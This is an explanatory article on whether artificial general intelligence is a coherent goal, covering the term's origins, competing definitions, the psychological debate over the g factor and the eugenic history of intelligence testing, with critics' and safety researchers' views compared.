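# Is artificial general intelligence a coherent goal? The doubts of AI ethics critics and the replies of safety researchers

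## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and what do its critics doubt?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed kind of AI that could do a very wide range of tasks at or above human level. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which does one job or a small family of jobs, such as playing chess or recognising faces. Several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build AGI. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told reporters in September 2026 that in his own view the company had reached it (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

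Many AI ethics scholars doubt that artificial general intelligence is a definite goal. Many AI safety researchers reply that they worry about what AI systems can do, whatever those systems are called.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud warned a conference on molecular nanotechnology that new technologies, including "advanced artificial general intelligence", could set off arms races too fast for anyone to stop. Gubrud used the term for systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. These systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace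 people in work ranging from running a mine to planning a battle. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) credit Gubrud with the first use, but omit the words "industrial or military" when quoting the definition.

The people who popularized the term did not know of Gubrud's paper. In the early 2000s, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book, with the working title "Real AI", about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought the title too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former colleague who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The exact year is uncertain. Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*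 (2011) gives "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, give 2001.

Goertzel disliked the older term "strong AI" because it implied that existing programs were "weak", which seemed an unfair description of a chess computer like Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines can have minds. He also liked that "artificial general intelligence" echoed the "g factor", the general factor that IQ tests are supposed to measure, though critics now hold that echo against the term. He acknowledged that the name had other weaknesses, since no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a wholly clear idea of what intelligence is, but he kept it because he thought it was better than the alternatives.

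### Four definitions and one imagined system

Definitions have multiplied since then. The best known is in OpenAI's charter, which The Next Web reported in April 2018 in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), restates the company's mission without defining AGI.

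Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter offered a far more abstract definition. They gathered more than seventy definitions of intelligence from other authors and condensed the common features into one sentence in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007): "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that acts, whether a person, an animal or a program. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they argued that intelligence has no observable consequences unless the agent has an objective, and that coping with one fixed, familiar environment is not enough. They also turned the sentence into a formula. Their definition remains among the closest things to a consensus definition, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026).

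Other researchers define AGI as human-level performance on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at what a well-educated individual can usually do, rather than the pooled knowledge of all such individuals. The definition excludes economic value, and it leaves out motor skills and touch because it is meant to measure the mind rather than limbs or sensors. Burnell and colleagues split cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose comparing a system on each faculty with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

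A fourth group of definitions would require the machine to have a body. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed in 2010 that a machine should be able to walk into an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) includes this test in a table of definitions. The table also includes a later proposal by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which requires a single system to pass at least three of five tasks, including making coffee.

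Suppose that a company builds a system that proves new theorems, writes large pieces of software and handles other desk work as well as a trained adult. Engineers then connect it to a robot and send it into a stranger's kitchen, where it breaks the cups and fails to find the coffee. Has the company built AGI?

| Definition | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Unclear | How much valuable work happens at a desk, and whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages |
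| Legg and Hutter's sentence | Neither yes nor no | The sentence yields a degree of intelligence and sets no point at which AGI begins |
| Human level on most cognitive tasks | Probably yes | Whether moving a robot's arm counts as cognition |
| Coffee test | No | The kitchen |

Even the "probably" in the third row hides a disagreement about whether physical skills count. *A Definition of AGI* excludes kitchen work by design, but Burnell and colleagues include motor movements in the faculty they call "generation", so a system with a clumsy robot might not pass. The four verdicts do not rest on different beliefs about what the machine can do, so further testing would not reconcile them.

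Whether current systems count as AGI also depends on the definition. Two weeks after Brockman's announcement, Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties. The confusion arises partly because people conflate how well a system performs with how many kinds of task it can attempt. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else. The first large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word) were barely articulate, but people could ask them about almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google therefore thinks AGI arrived with language models. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do while having read far less.

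### The critics and the safety researchers

The critics in this debate mostly study present harms, power and accountability in AI. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, have traced the pursuit of AGI to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics. In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) object that AGI "famously lacks a precise meaning" and that talk of it helps technology companies escape accountability while they collect investment and public money. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, and Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, wrote *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* with fourteen others. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published the journalist Brian Merchant's analysis of the part AGI has played in OpenAI's business plans.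 These critics do not agree on everything. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) caution other sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, against treating AGI as a more uniform target than it is.

Safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause large-scale or irreversible harm, and how to prevent it. They work in universities, in non-profits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and inside the AI companies themselves. The best-known scientists to have warned of such harm are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Some safety researchers find the usual definitions of AGI as loose as the critics do. The physicist Anthony Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that "human-level AI" is a poor description because it does not settle which humans or which capabilities are meant.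 He proposes reserving "AGI" for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Others adopt Legg and Hutter's abstract definition. It "measures what matters for control", according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), because the more intelligent of two agents with conflicting goals will typically get its way.

So the two camps do not divide neatly over whether the word is vague. They differ more over what follows if it is.

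### Constructs and construct validity

Part of the dispute is about measurement, for which both sides borrow two terms from psychology. A construct is a property, such as anxiety or intelligence, that people cannot observe directly and must infer from measurements. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure.

A driving test, for example, is meant to measure the construct of safe driving. The examiner cannot observe this construct directly, so they use forty minutes of steering, braking and parking to infer how the learner will drive for years afterwards. Suppose the test centre always uses the same route and the local driving schools find out which. Learners rehearse its junctions, and the pass rate rises without the roads becoming safer. The examiner's marks still accurately record what happened on the route, but the test now lacks construct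 validity because those marks are poor evidence of safe driving.

The same thing can happen to tests of AI. Burnell and colleagues warn that results may not reflect a system's general capabilities if the test fails to isolate the faculty it is meant to measure, or if the system had prior exposure to the test material. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a long-running debate over whether benchmarks of "language understanding" measure understanding at all.

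A harder problem than the rehearsed route is that safe driving may not be a single ability. A person may drive very well on motorways and dangerously in car parks because the two require unrelated skills. In that case a better test would not help, because no single mark could describe both skills.

### Five claims that "AGI is incoherent" can make

People who call AGI incoherent may be making any of five claims. Each can be true while the others are false, so evidence for one need not support the others.

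Hanna and Bender's first complaint is that the term has no shared meaning. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the result an "illusion of consensus", in which researchers use one term, assume they share a goal, and never argue openly about what the goal should be. The kitchen example strongly supports this claim, but the claim is only about usage. A term can have several meanings that are each coherent, just as "football" means different games in London and Dallas, each with a good rulebook.

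Some critics argue that the word "intelligence" does not name a single property. Everybody understands the phrase "good with her hands", yet a surgeon, a potter and a pickpocket may have no particular ability in common. Intelligence could be like that even if all researchers adopted one definition. These critics draw on a long dispute in psychology about g, particularly over whether the correlations among people's test scores come from one underlying cause. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note in *Unsocial Intelligence* that the same correlations are compatible with many other causal explanations.

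Definitions of AGI hide value judgements. Philosophers call a concept thick when it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does, and *Unsocial Intelligence* classes intelligence as a thick concept. Measuring AGI by paid work treats unpaid work as less important, and leaving out kitchen tasks ranks mental abilities above physical ones. The paper accepts that any account of what is worth building must make value judgements, but it criticises researchers for presenting them as technical decisions. This claim could be correct without making AGI meaningless or useless, since health is also a thick concept and doctors can still measure much of it and aim at it.

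One objection is that nothing could be general in the required sense. Humans are the usual model of general intelligence, but *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that they don't qualify, and concludes that "human-level" and "general" are two different targets. This objection can hold even if the term is clear, just as a perpetual motion machine is easy to define but impossible to build. The objection is serious if "general" means "able to do anything whatever". But if it means "able to do many more kinds of thing than a chess program", Goertzel could grant the point, as he did in 2011, without weakening his position, since some systems are still more general than others.

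One objection is that AGI is unfit as an engineering goal. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, Gebru and Torres argue that a system meant to work in any environment has no such conditions. A more precise definition would not be enough to answer this objection. According to press reports, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that AGI would count as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate $100 billion in profits. That target is measurable, but an engineer could not use it to decide what to build or to judge whether the system is safe. Vagueness alone does not rule out a goal either. If the field must have one overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would make it "the support and benefit of human beings", which is no easier to define than AGI and just as dependent on values.

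## Is there a single general ability behind human test scores?

The critics who deny that "intelligence" names a single property are joining an argument that psychologists have had since 1904. It began with the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests are very different. Nearly everyone in the argument accepts this finding, but they disagree about what explains it.

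### Spearman's discovery

The English psychologist Charles Spearman wanted to know whether psychologists' simple laboratory measurements had anything to do with cleverness in ordinary life. For *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he compared schoolchildren's exam results with their ability to tell apart musical tones, shades and weights. His main series of tests covered only 22 pupils at a preparatory school.

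A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when two tests place everybody identically, 0 when a person's mark on one does not help predict their mark on the other, and negative when high marks on one go with low marks on the other. Among Spearman's pupils, classics correlated 0.83 with French, 0.70 with mathematics and 0.63 with music. The lowest correlation in the table, between musical talent and the ability to tell two tones apart, was still 0.40. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every correlation is positive, the positive manifold.

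Spearman also noticed a pattern in the sizes of the correlations. Classics correlated with English, mathematics, tone discrimination and music at 0.78, 0.70, 0.66 and 0.63, and French correlated with the same four at 0.67, 0.67, 0.65 and 0.57. The classics figures are 1.02 to 1.16 times the French ones, and Spearman thought this ratio would be constant if there were no measurement error. He explained the pattern by supposing that all the subjects were "saturated with some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", some more heavily than others. He left open what this function was, and later suggested a kind of mental energy. Several of his opponents went on to propose a group of functions, the possibility he had put in brackets.

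### How factor analysis produces g

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measurements by a few unobserved variables. Spearman's version has one variable that all the tests share, which he called g, and one further variable for each test:

score = loading × g + specific part

The loading measures how strongly the test depends on g. The specific part, s, covers everything that affects only this test. Analysts put all the scores in standard units, so that the average is 0 and the variance, a measure of spread, is 1. For a test with a loading of 0.8, the standardized score is then z = 0.8g + 0.6s. The squares of the two coefficients, 0.64 and 0.36, add up to the total variance of 1, so g accounts for 64% of the variance in that test's scores.

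When scores are in standard units, the correlation between two tests is the average, across everyone tested, of one score multiplied by the other. Each score is a loading times g plus a specific part, so multiplying two scores gives four terms. Three of them contain a specific part, and these average to zero because the specific parts are unrelated to g or to one another. The remaining term is the product of the two loadings times g², and g² averages 1, so the correlation is the product of the loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42.

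A real analyst can observe only the correlations and has to work out the loadings from them. Multiplying the first test's two correlations and dividing by the correlation between the other two tests gives 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, the square of the first test's loading.

Three tests are too few to check the model. As the educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson explains in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (1951), a single factor will fit any three positive correlations as long as none is smaller than the product of the other two. With a fourth test, the model can fail. If the fourth test has a loading of 0.5, it should correlate with tests 1, 2 and 3 at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. The correlation of tests 1 and 3 times that of tests 2 and 4 (0.48 × 0.35) must then equal the correlation of tests 1 and 4 times that of tests 2 and 3 (0.40 × 0.42), and both products are 0.168. Spearman checked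 real data for this equality and found it often enough to believe in g. Where it failed, his followers added a few "group factors", such as verbal ability, that only some of the tests shared.

### Thomson's model without a general ability

Thomson spent much of his career showing that Spearman's pattern does not require g. For *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), he and his students threw 145 dice 36 times, as though giving ten tests to 36 boys. A boy's score on each test was the total of a particular set of dice. Of these dice, 109 counted towards only one test, and the other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five. No die counted towards all ten, so there was no general factor. Spearman's criterion for a general factor was a value of 1, and Thomson's dice gave 1.04 on the ordinary version and 1.01 on a stricter one.

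Thomson had arranged the overlaps among these dice deliberately, so a defender of g could call the result contrived. His later model leaves the overlaps to chance. He supposed that the mind contains a very large number of small, independent processes, which he called bonds, and that each test uses a random share of them. People differ in which bonds they have. Two tests correlate because they use some of the same bonds.

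Suppose there are 10,000 bonds, all equally important. Test 1 draws on 6,400 of them (a share of 0.64) and test 2 on 4,900 (a share of 0.49). Because the draws are random, about 49% of test 1's bonds, or 3,136, will also belong to test 2. The correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of the product of the two totals: 3,136 ÷ √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56. The total number of bonds cancels out, so the expected correlation is the square root of the product of the two shares. Suppose also that a third test has a share of 0.36.

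| Tests | One general factor | Random draws on many bonds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42 |

The columns agree for any loadings because each share is the square of a loading. A particular draw can differ from the expected values, but the differences shrink as the number of bonds grows. Thomson worked through 1,078,110 cases for an imaginary mind with twelve bonds and found that the variance of the departures from Spearman's equality was less than half the variance with six.

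So correlations alone cannot show that test scores have a common cause. David Bartholomew, Michael Allerhand and Ian Deary agree in *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), calling the two models statistically indistinguishable but radically different as accounts of how the brain works. Thomson himself warned in 1916 against concluding that general ability was a fiction. His result leaves the question open, so settling it requires another kind of evidence.

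Some of that other evidence counts against Thomson. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) reports three difficulties raised by the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests load heavily on g, although a narrow test should draw on few bonds. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, while some seemingly unrelated tests correlate highly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, whereas losing widely shared bonds should harm many abilities at once. Thomson had a partial answer, that tests might draw on "sub-pools" of the mind, but each added sub-pool makes his model less simple.

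Tredoux (2025) makes a more basic objection in *A Gaggle of g's*. If every bond can help with every test, each bond is already a small piece of general ability, and Thomson has only replaced one g with thousands of smaller ones. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Thomson abolished generality, since on his model a person with more bonds will tend to do better at almost everything. But the critics claim that intelligence is not a *single* property, and a count of thousands of unrelated advantages is a single property only in the sense that a person's total wealth is.

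### Two newer explanations

Van der Maas and colleagues offer an account called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as children grow. They compare the mind to a lake. Some lakes may have clearer water, more plant life and larger fish stocks than others, and a factor analysis of lakes might well produce a general factor. An ecologist would not need a "lake energy" to explain it, because the parts of an ecosystem support one another. In the same way, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which make more efficient use of memory.

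The model borrows its mathematics from the study of animal populations. For each ability x, the rate of growth is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The first term makes the ability grow at a speed set by a and level off at a limit K, which stands for resources such as the size or speed of a neural system. The second term adds the boost from each of the other abilities, with M as the strength of that boost. When growth stops, each ability equals its own limit plus the boosts from the others: xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

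In an example with only two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, each helps the other with a strength of 0.5. A child with a limit of 4 for both ends up at 8 for both. A child with a limit of 10 for vocabulary and 4 for reasoning ends up at 16 for vocabulary and 12 for reasoning. The second child's reasoning is 50% higher than the first's, even though their limits for reasoning are the same. If the two limits vary equally and independently across a population, the adult abilities correlate at 0.8.

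Researchers can test mutualism by following people over time. It predicts that young people with larger vocabularies will gain more in reasoning and that better reasoners will gain more vocabulary, and researchers have found both effects. These findings support mutualism more strongly than another fit to adult test scores would, but they do not prove that abilities strengthening one another produce the whole positive manifold.

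Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, look instead at what happens during a test. A child solving a word problem about trains must know some arithmetic, but must also keep the question in mind, ignore irrelevant details and stay on task. The last three are examples of what psychologists call executive processes, which many kinds of test require. Weak executive processes can therefore cause a child to fail verbal, spatial and numerical tests, however good the child's specific skills are. Strong executive processes do not guarantee success, because the child may still not know the arithmetic.

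This bottleneck would explain why, as Kovacs and Conway (2019) report in *What Is IQ?*, correlations between tests are lower among people of high ability. These people seldom fail for lack of attention, so their scores mostly reflect separate skills. Neither Spearman's equation nor Thomson's shares would lead one to expect the lower correlations. The theory also fits the finding that a person's worst performances predict g better than their best ones. Kovacs and Conway deny that the theory brings g back under the name of executive control. They describe executive functioning as a collection of processes, none of which has to take part in every test. They concede that the theory still needs a more exact account of these processes.

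Contrary to the usual explanation, Kovacs and Conway think that g is a result of the correlations among abilities, not their cause. They see it as an index, like the index of socioeconomic status that sociologists calculate from income, education and occupation. Nobody earns a high income because of a high score on that index.

### Gould's charge of reification

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on g. He accused Spearman and his successors of reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing. He argued that factor analysis will extract a general factor from any set of positively correlated measurements, and that such a factor may mean nothing. For example, Gould's age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, his pet turtle's weight and the average distance between galaxies would all rise over a decade,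 and so would yield a strong general factor even though they have no common cause.

Gould's other argument was geometric. If tests are drawn as arrows, with strongly correlated tests pointing in similar directions, Spearman's axis runs through the middle of the whole bundle. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone instead placed several axes through clusters within the bundle and identified these with separate abilities, such as verbal comprehension and spatial visualisation. Both sets of axes describe the same data, so Gould concluded that an ability that appears or disappears with the choice of axes cannot be a thing in the head.

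The psychologist John Carroll replied in a 1995 review that Gould had misunderstood the nature and purpose of factor analysis. Analysts treat a factor as a hypothesis to test against further data. For *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), Carroll had reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results and concluded that a general factor stood above the narrower ones. The correlations among Thurstone's abilities also weaken the geometrical argument, because a factor analysis of them produces a general factor again.

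However, according to Kovacs and Conway, a general factor is a mathematical consequence of the positive manifold, so g is "essentially a more sophisticated way of restating" that different tests correlate. Gould was wrong to suggest that g is an accident of technique, but right that finding it does not reveal a cause.

Defenders of g also point out that it is stable across different collections of tests. In *Just One g*, Wendy Johnson and colleagues (2004) gave three separate test batteries to 436 adults and found that the three general factors correlated at 0.99 or higher. This rules out the idea that g depends on one test-maker's tastes. It does not favour Spearman over Thomson, because Thomson's model also predicts that large, varied batteries would agree, since each would draw on nearly all of the mind's bonds.

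Their most practical argument is that intelligence scores predict school results. Bettina Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligence and School Grades*, pooled 240 samples and estimated the correlation between intelligence and grades at 0.54. Deary and colleagues (2007), in *Intelligence and Educational Achievement*, followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between g at age 11 and a general factor of examination results at 16. The second figure is higher partly because it compares two factors, and the analysis removes much of the noise in individual tests.

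Estimates of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance have fallen. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's influential 1998 review put it at 0.51. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) lowered it to 0.31, mainly because they judged that earlier reviewers had corrected too much for the narrow range of ability among people employers had already hired. When Sackett's group later confined the analysis to studies from this century, the figure was 0.22. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that the predictor accounts for. That share is about 29% for school grades, using Roth's estimate, and about 5% for job performance, using the latest one.

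Even 0.22 can be useful to an organisation that hires thousands of people. But predictive success, like stability, cannot show whether g is a cause. Socioeconomic status predicts health even though it is an index. The questions of prediction and cause are separate enough that Deary, one of the leading researchers on what g predicts, also helped to revive Thomson's model in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009).

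In 1923, soon after the US Army's mass testing had made intelligence a public controversy, the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring proposed a way to avoid the question. "Intelligence is what the tests test," he wrote in *The New Republic*. He meant this as a narrow starting definition that further observation might extend, though people often repeat it as a joke at psychology's expense. Kovacs and Conway still recommend taking a definition of this kind seriously. Nobody can accuse psychologists who use it of inventing a hidden substance, but "intelligence" then has a meaning only where there are suitable tests and people who have taken them.

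### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

Most psychologists who build intelligence tests today use more than g. Spearman's pupil Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, the knowledge and skills they have acquired. Fluid ability tends to decline from early adulthood, while vocabulary holds up for decades, so a single score hides an important difference. Cattell's student John Horn added further abilities. In the late 1990s, Kevin McGrew combined their work with Carroll's into what is now the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model.

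The model has three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as spelling or memory for digits. The next level contains roughly ten broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, working memory, long-term storage and retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Most versions also include reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. Tests of the same broad ability correlate more strongly with one another than with other tests. Vocabulary, for instance, correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with the ability to rotate shapes mentally.

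Carroll and Horn disagreed about g, the general factor at the top of the hierarchy. Carroll believed in it, while Horn rejected it and thought the evidence supported nothing above the broad abilities. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) describes wide agreement on a hierarchy with g at the top, but also notes that specific abilities improve predictions of life outcomes. Kovacs and Conway accept the hierarchy but treat g as an index, while allowing that the broad abilities may be real causes of performance. They also recommend reporting a profile of strengths and weaknesses alongside the overall score, especially for people of high ability, whose separate scores differ most.

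A psychologist can therefore use the model without deciding whether general intelligence exists. So can an AI researcher who uses the model's broad abilities as a checklist, as *A Definition of AGI* does.

### From people to machines

Factor analysis can be applied to anything that takes tests, and researchers have begun to apply it to collections of AI models. The meaning of the results is less certain. g describes how people in a group *differ*. A single person or machine has test scores but no correlations between them, so the result depends on which models are in the group. If developers with more money train larger models on more data, and those models improve at everything, the analysis will produce a strong general factor. The scores would move together, like the rising figures in Gould's example, and the factor might reflect little more than the developers' budgets.

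A tester also can't assume that inferences based on human correlations apply to machines. An employer who watches an applicant solve hard puzzles can reasonably expect them to write a clear letter, because those abilities go together in people. They don't go together in a pocket calculator. The imagined system in the previous section proves theorems but breaks the cups, a combination that would be startling in a mathematician but isn't evidence that the machine is faulty. A machine's score on a human IQ test measures how it did on those questions, and finding out whether the score predicts anything else requires new evidence about machines.

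The rival explanations of g suggest what that evidence could look like. If Kovacs and Conway are right, human abilities correlate partly because the same limits on attention and working memory constrain them all. A machine with different limits could have a very different profile of abilities. Mutualism suggests a training experiment in which researchers teach a machine one skill and measure whether others improve. Thomson's model suggests looking inside the system for components that many tasks share. A positive result in any of these studies would be a discovery about that kind of machine that research on people could not have guaranteed.

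The dispute over g supports the critics' objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity that a machine could have more of. It is much weaker evidence against the idea of a machine with very broad abilities. Thomson's imaginary mind has no general ability but can attempt every test, and Legg and Hutter's definition does not require one underlying power to explain an agent's success.

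## Does the history of eugenics count against the idea of general intelligence?

Eugenics was a political movement that aimed to improve the human population by influencing who had children. In the early twentieth century, while psychologists argued over what g was, eugenicists used intelligence test scores to help decide who should have no children. Some AI ethics critics argue that the idea of AGI inherits this history.

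The argument from eugenics could mean that the idea of general intelligence comes from eugenics, that the people building AGI hold eugenicists' attitudes today, or that the concept still contains a mistake the eugenicists made. A bad origin or bad attitudes would be reasons to distrust the people who use the idea, but only a surviving mistake could show that the idea itself is incoherent.

### Galton, Binet and the American testers

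In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), the English scientist Francis Galton set out to show that children inherit mental ability and that it determines who succeeds in life. In 1883 he coined the word "eugenics" for the science of giving "the more suitable races or strains of blood" an advantage over the rest. He thought the poor were poor because they were less intelligent, and he wanted to discourage them from having children, as Stephen Cave recounts in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020).

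Galton had a theory of intelligence before he had a way to measure it. In 1884 he opened a laboratory at a London exhibition, where more than 9,000 visitors took tests of eyesight, grip and reaction time. Such tests turned out to be poor measures of mental ability. In 1901 the psychologist Clark Wissler found almost no correlation between Columbia University students' reaction times and their grades.

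The first test that resembled a modern intelligence test was designed to find schoolchildren who needed special teaching, which the French government wanted to do. The psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon published it in 1905. It had thirty short tasks, ranging from following a lighted match with the eyes to explaining the difference between abstract words. Their 1908 revision gave each child a mental age, the age at which a typical child could do the same tasks. Binet did not intend the scale to rank ordinary children, and he attacked the "brutal pessimism" of people who thought a child's intelligence could never increase. But he was not sceptical of general ability. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* includes a definition in which he calls judgement "a fundamental faculty" in intelligence.

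Henry Goddard brought the test to the United States in 1908. He directed research at a New Jersey institution for people whom doctors then called feeble-minded, and he believed that the condition was hereditary and that nobody who had it should become a parent. In 1913 he sent assistants to test immigrants at Ellis Island. They passed over people who seemed obviously normal or disabled, tested about 150 of the rest, and classed around four in five as feeble-minded. Goddard thought poor living conditions explained this result better than heredity did. By 1928 he had abandoned so much of his earlier programme that he said he had gone over to the enemy.

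Lewis Terman of Stanford University did more than anyone to turn Binet's test into a way of ranking people. His Stanford-Binet test of 1916 used the intelligence quotient, or IQ, which was then a child's mental age divided by their actual age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical eight-year-old had an IQ of 80. Terman predicted that researchers would discover "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence", and he worried about the "prolific breeding" of people he considered inferior.

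After the United States entered the First World War in 1917, psychologists led by Robert Yerkes persuaded the army to let them test recruits. They tested 1.75 million men. Those who could read English took a written test called Army Alpha, and the others took a picture test called Army Beta. One Alpha question asked whether Crisco was a patent medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food product. Crisco is a cooking fat, but an intelligent man who had just arrived from Naples had no reason to know that.

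Immigrants' average scores rose with the number of years they had lived in the country, as one would expect if the tests partly measured familiarity with American life. Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had worked on the tests, argued instead that each wave of immigrants was less intelligent than the one before. In *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), he ranked Americans by race, with a "Nordic race group" at the top and Black Americans at the bottom.

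Brigham withdrew this analysis in 1930. He now accepted that the tests could not fairly compare people who had grown up with different languages and customs. He also no longer believed that the army's subtests measured a single thing, so he saw no justification for combining them into one score. He accused his fellow testers of a "naming fallacy", in which they took a test score as evidence of a mental faculty with the same name. Gould made much the same charge against g half a century later. Brigham's book links the concept of general intelligence to the politics of eugenics unusually directly, because belief in a single measurable intelligence, as well as prejudice, helped produce its false conclusions.

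### Sterilisation and immigration

In 1924 Virginia passed a law that let state institutions sterilise patients whom they judged to have hereditary feeble-mindedness. Officials chose Carrie Buck for a test case. She was a teenager whose foster family had sent her to an institution after she became pregnant, and she later said that a relative of theirs had raped her. On the Stanford-Binet intelligence test she scored a mental age of nine, and her mother almost eight. A social worker testified that Buck's baby daughter looked "not quite normal". In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the US Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." The legal historian Paul Lombardo later discovered that the daughter had gone on to make her school's honour roll.

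State programmes sterilised more than 60,000 Americans over the twentieth century. California's ran from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used it as a template, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Trumpian “Common Sense” and the History of IQ Tests* points out that a person who scored 72 on an IQ test might escape sterilisation if the cut-off for intellectual disability was 70.

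Indiana passed the first eugenic sterilisation law in 1907, a year before Goddard imported Binet's intelligence scale, so the tests did not create these laws. Testing gave officials a precise-looking number, which helped them condemn people who seemed ordinary to their neighbours.

Historians disagree about how much the army results helped to restrict immigration. The Immigration Act of 1924 limited each nationality to 2% of its numbers in the 1890 census, which predated most immigration from southern and eastern Europe. The psychologist Leon Kamin argued in 1974 that the tests strongly influenced the law, and Gould later agreed. Cave also writes that Brigham's work contributed to stricter laws. In 1983 the psychologists Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein replied that the Act does not mention intelligence tests, that Congress called none of the leading testers as witnesses, and that test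 results came up only once in more than 600 pages of floor debate, and then only to be criticized. Congress had also passed its first quotas by nationality in 1921, two years before Brigham's book.

Herrnstein was hardly neutral, since he later co-wrote *The Bell Curve*. Critics objected that looking for influence only in floor debates was too narrow. The House immigration committee had its own eugenics expert, Harry Laughlin, who supplied it with figures about supposedly inferior immigrants. There is strong evidence that eugenics influenced the Act, but only weak evidence that the Act would have been different without the army tests.

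### Cave on intelligence and the right to rule

Cave asks what people have used the concept of intelligence for, rather than what intelligence is. He starts with Aristotle, who held that people who possess reason are by nature meant to rule and others to obey. Aristotle thought that men generally had more reason than women, and that people who worked with their minds had more than people who worked with their bodies. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans valued virtues such as piety more than reason, and justified power by inheritance or divine right.

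From the seventeenth century, Aristotle's argument became useful again to republicans, who wanted to replace hereditary rulers with talented ones, and to colonial powers, which wanted a moral justification for conquest. A shift from the idea of mind to the idea of intelligence also helped the argument. Earlier thinkers often treated the mind as something every person had equally and wholly at birth, whereas intelligence comes in degrees. If some people have more of it than others, it is possible to rank them, and then to argue that those at the top should govern the rest.

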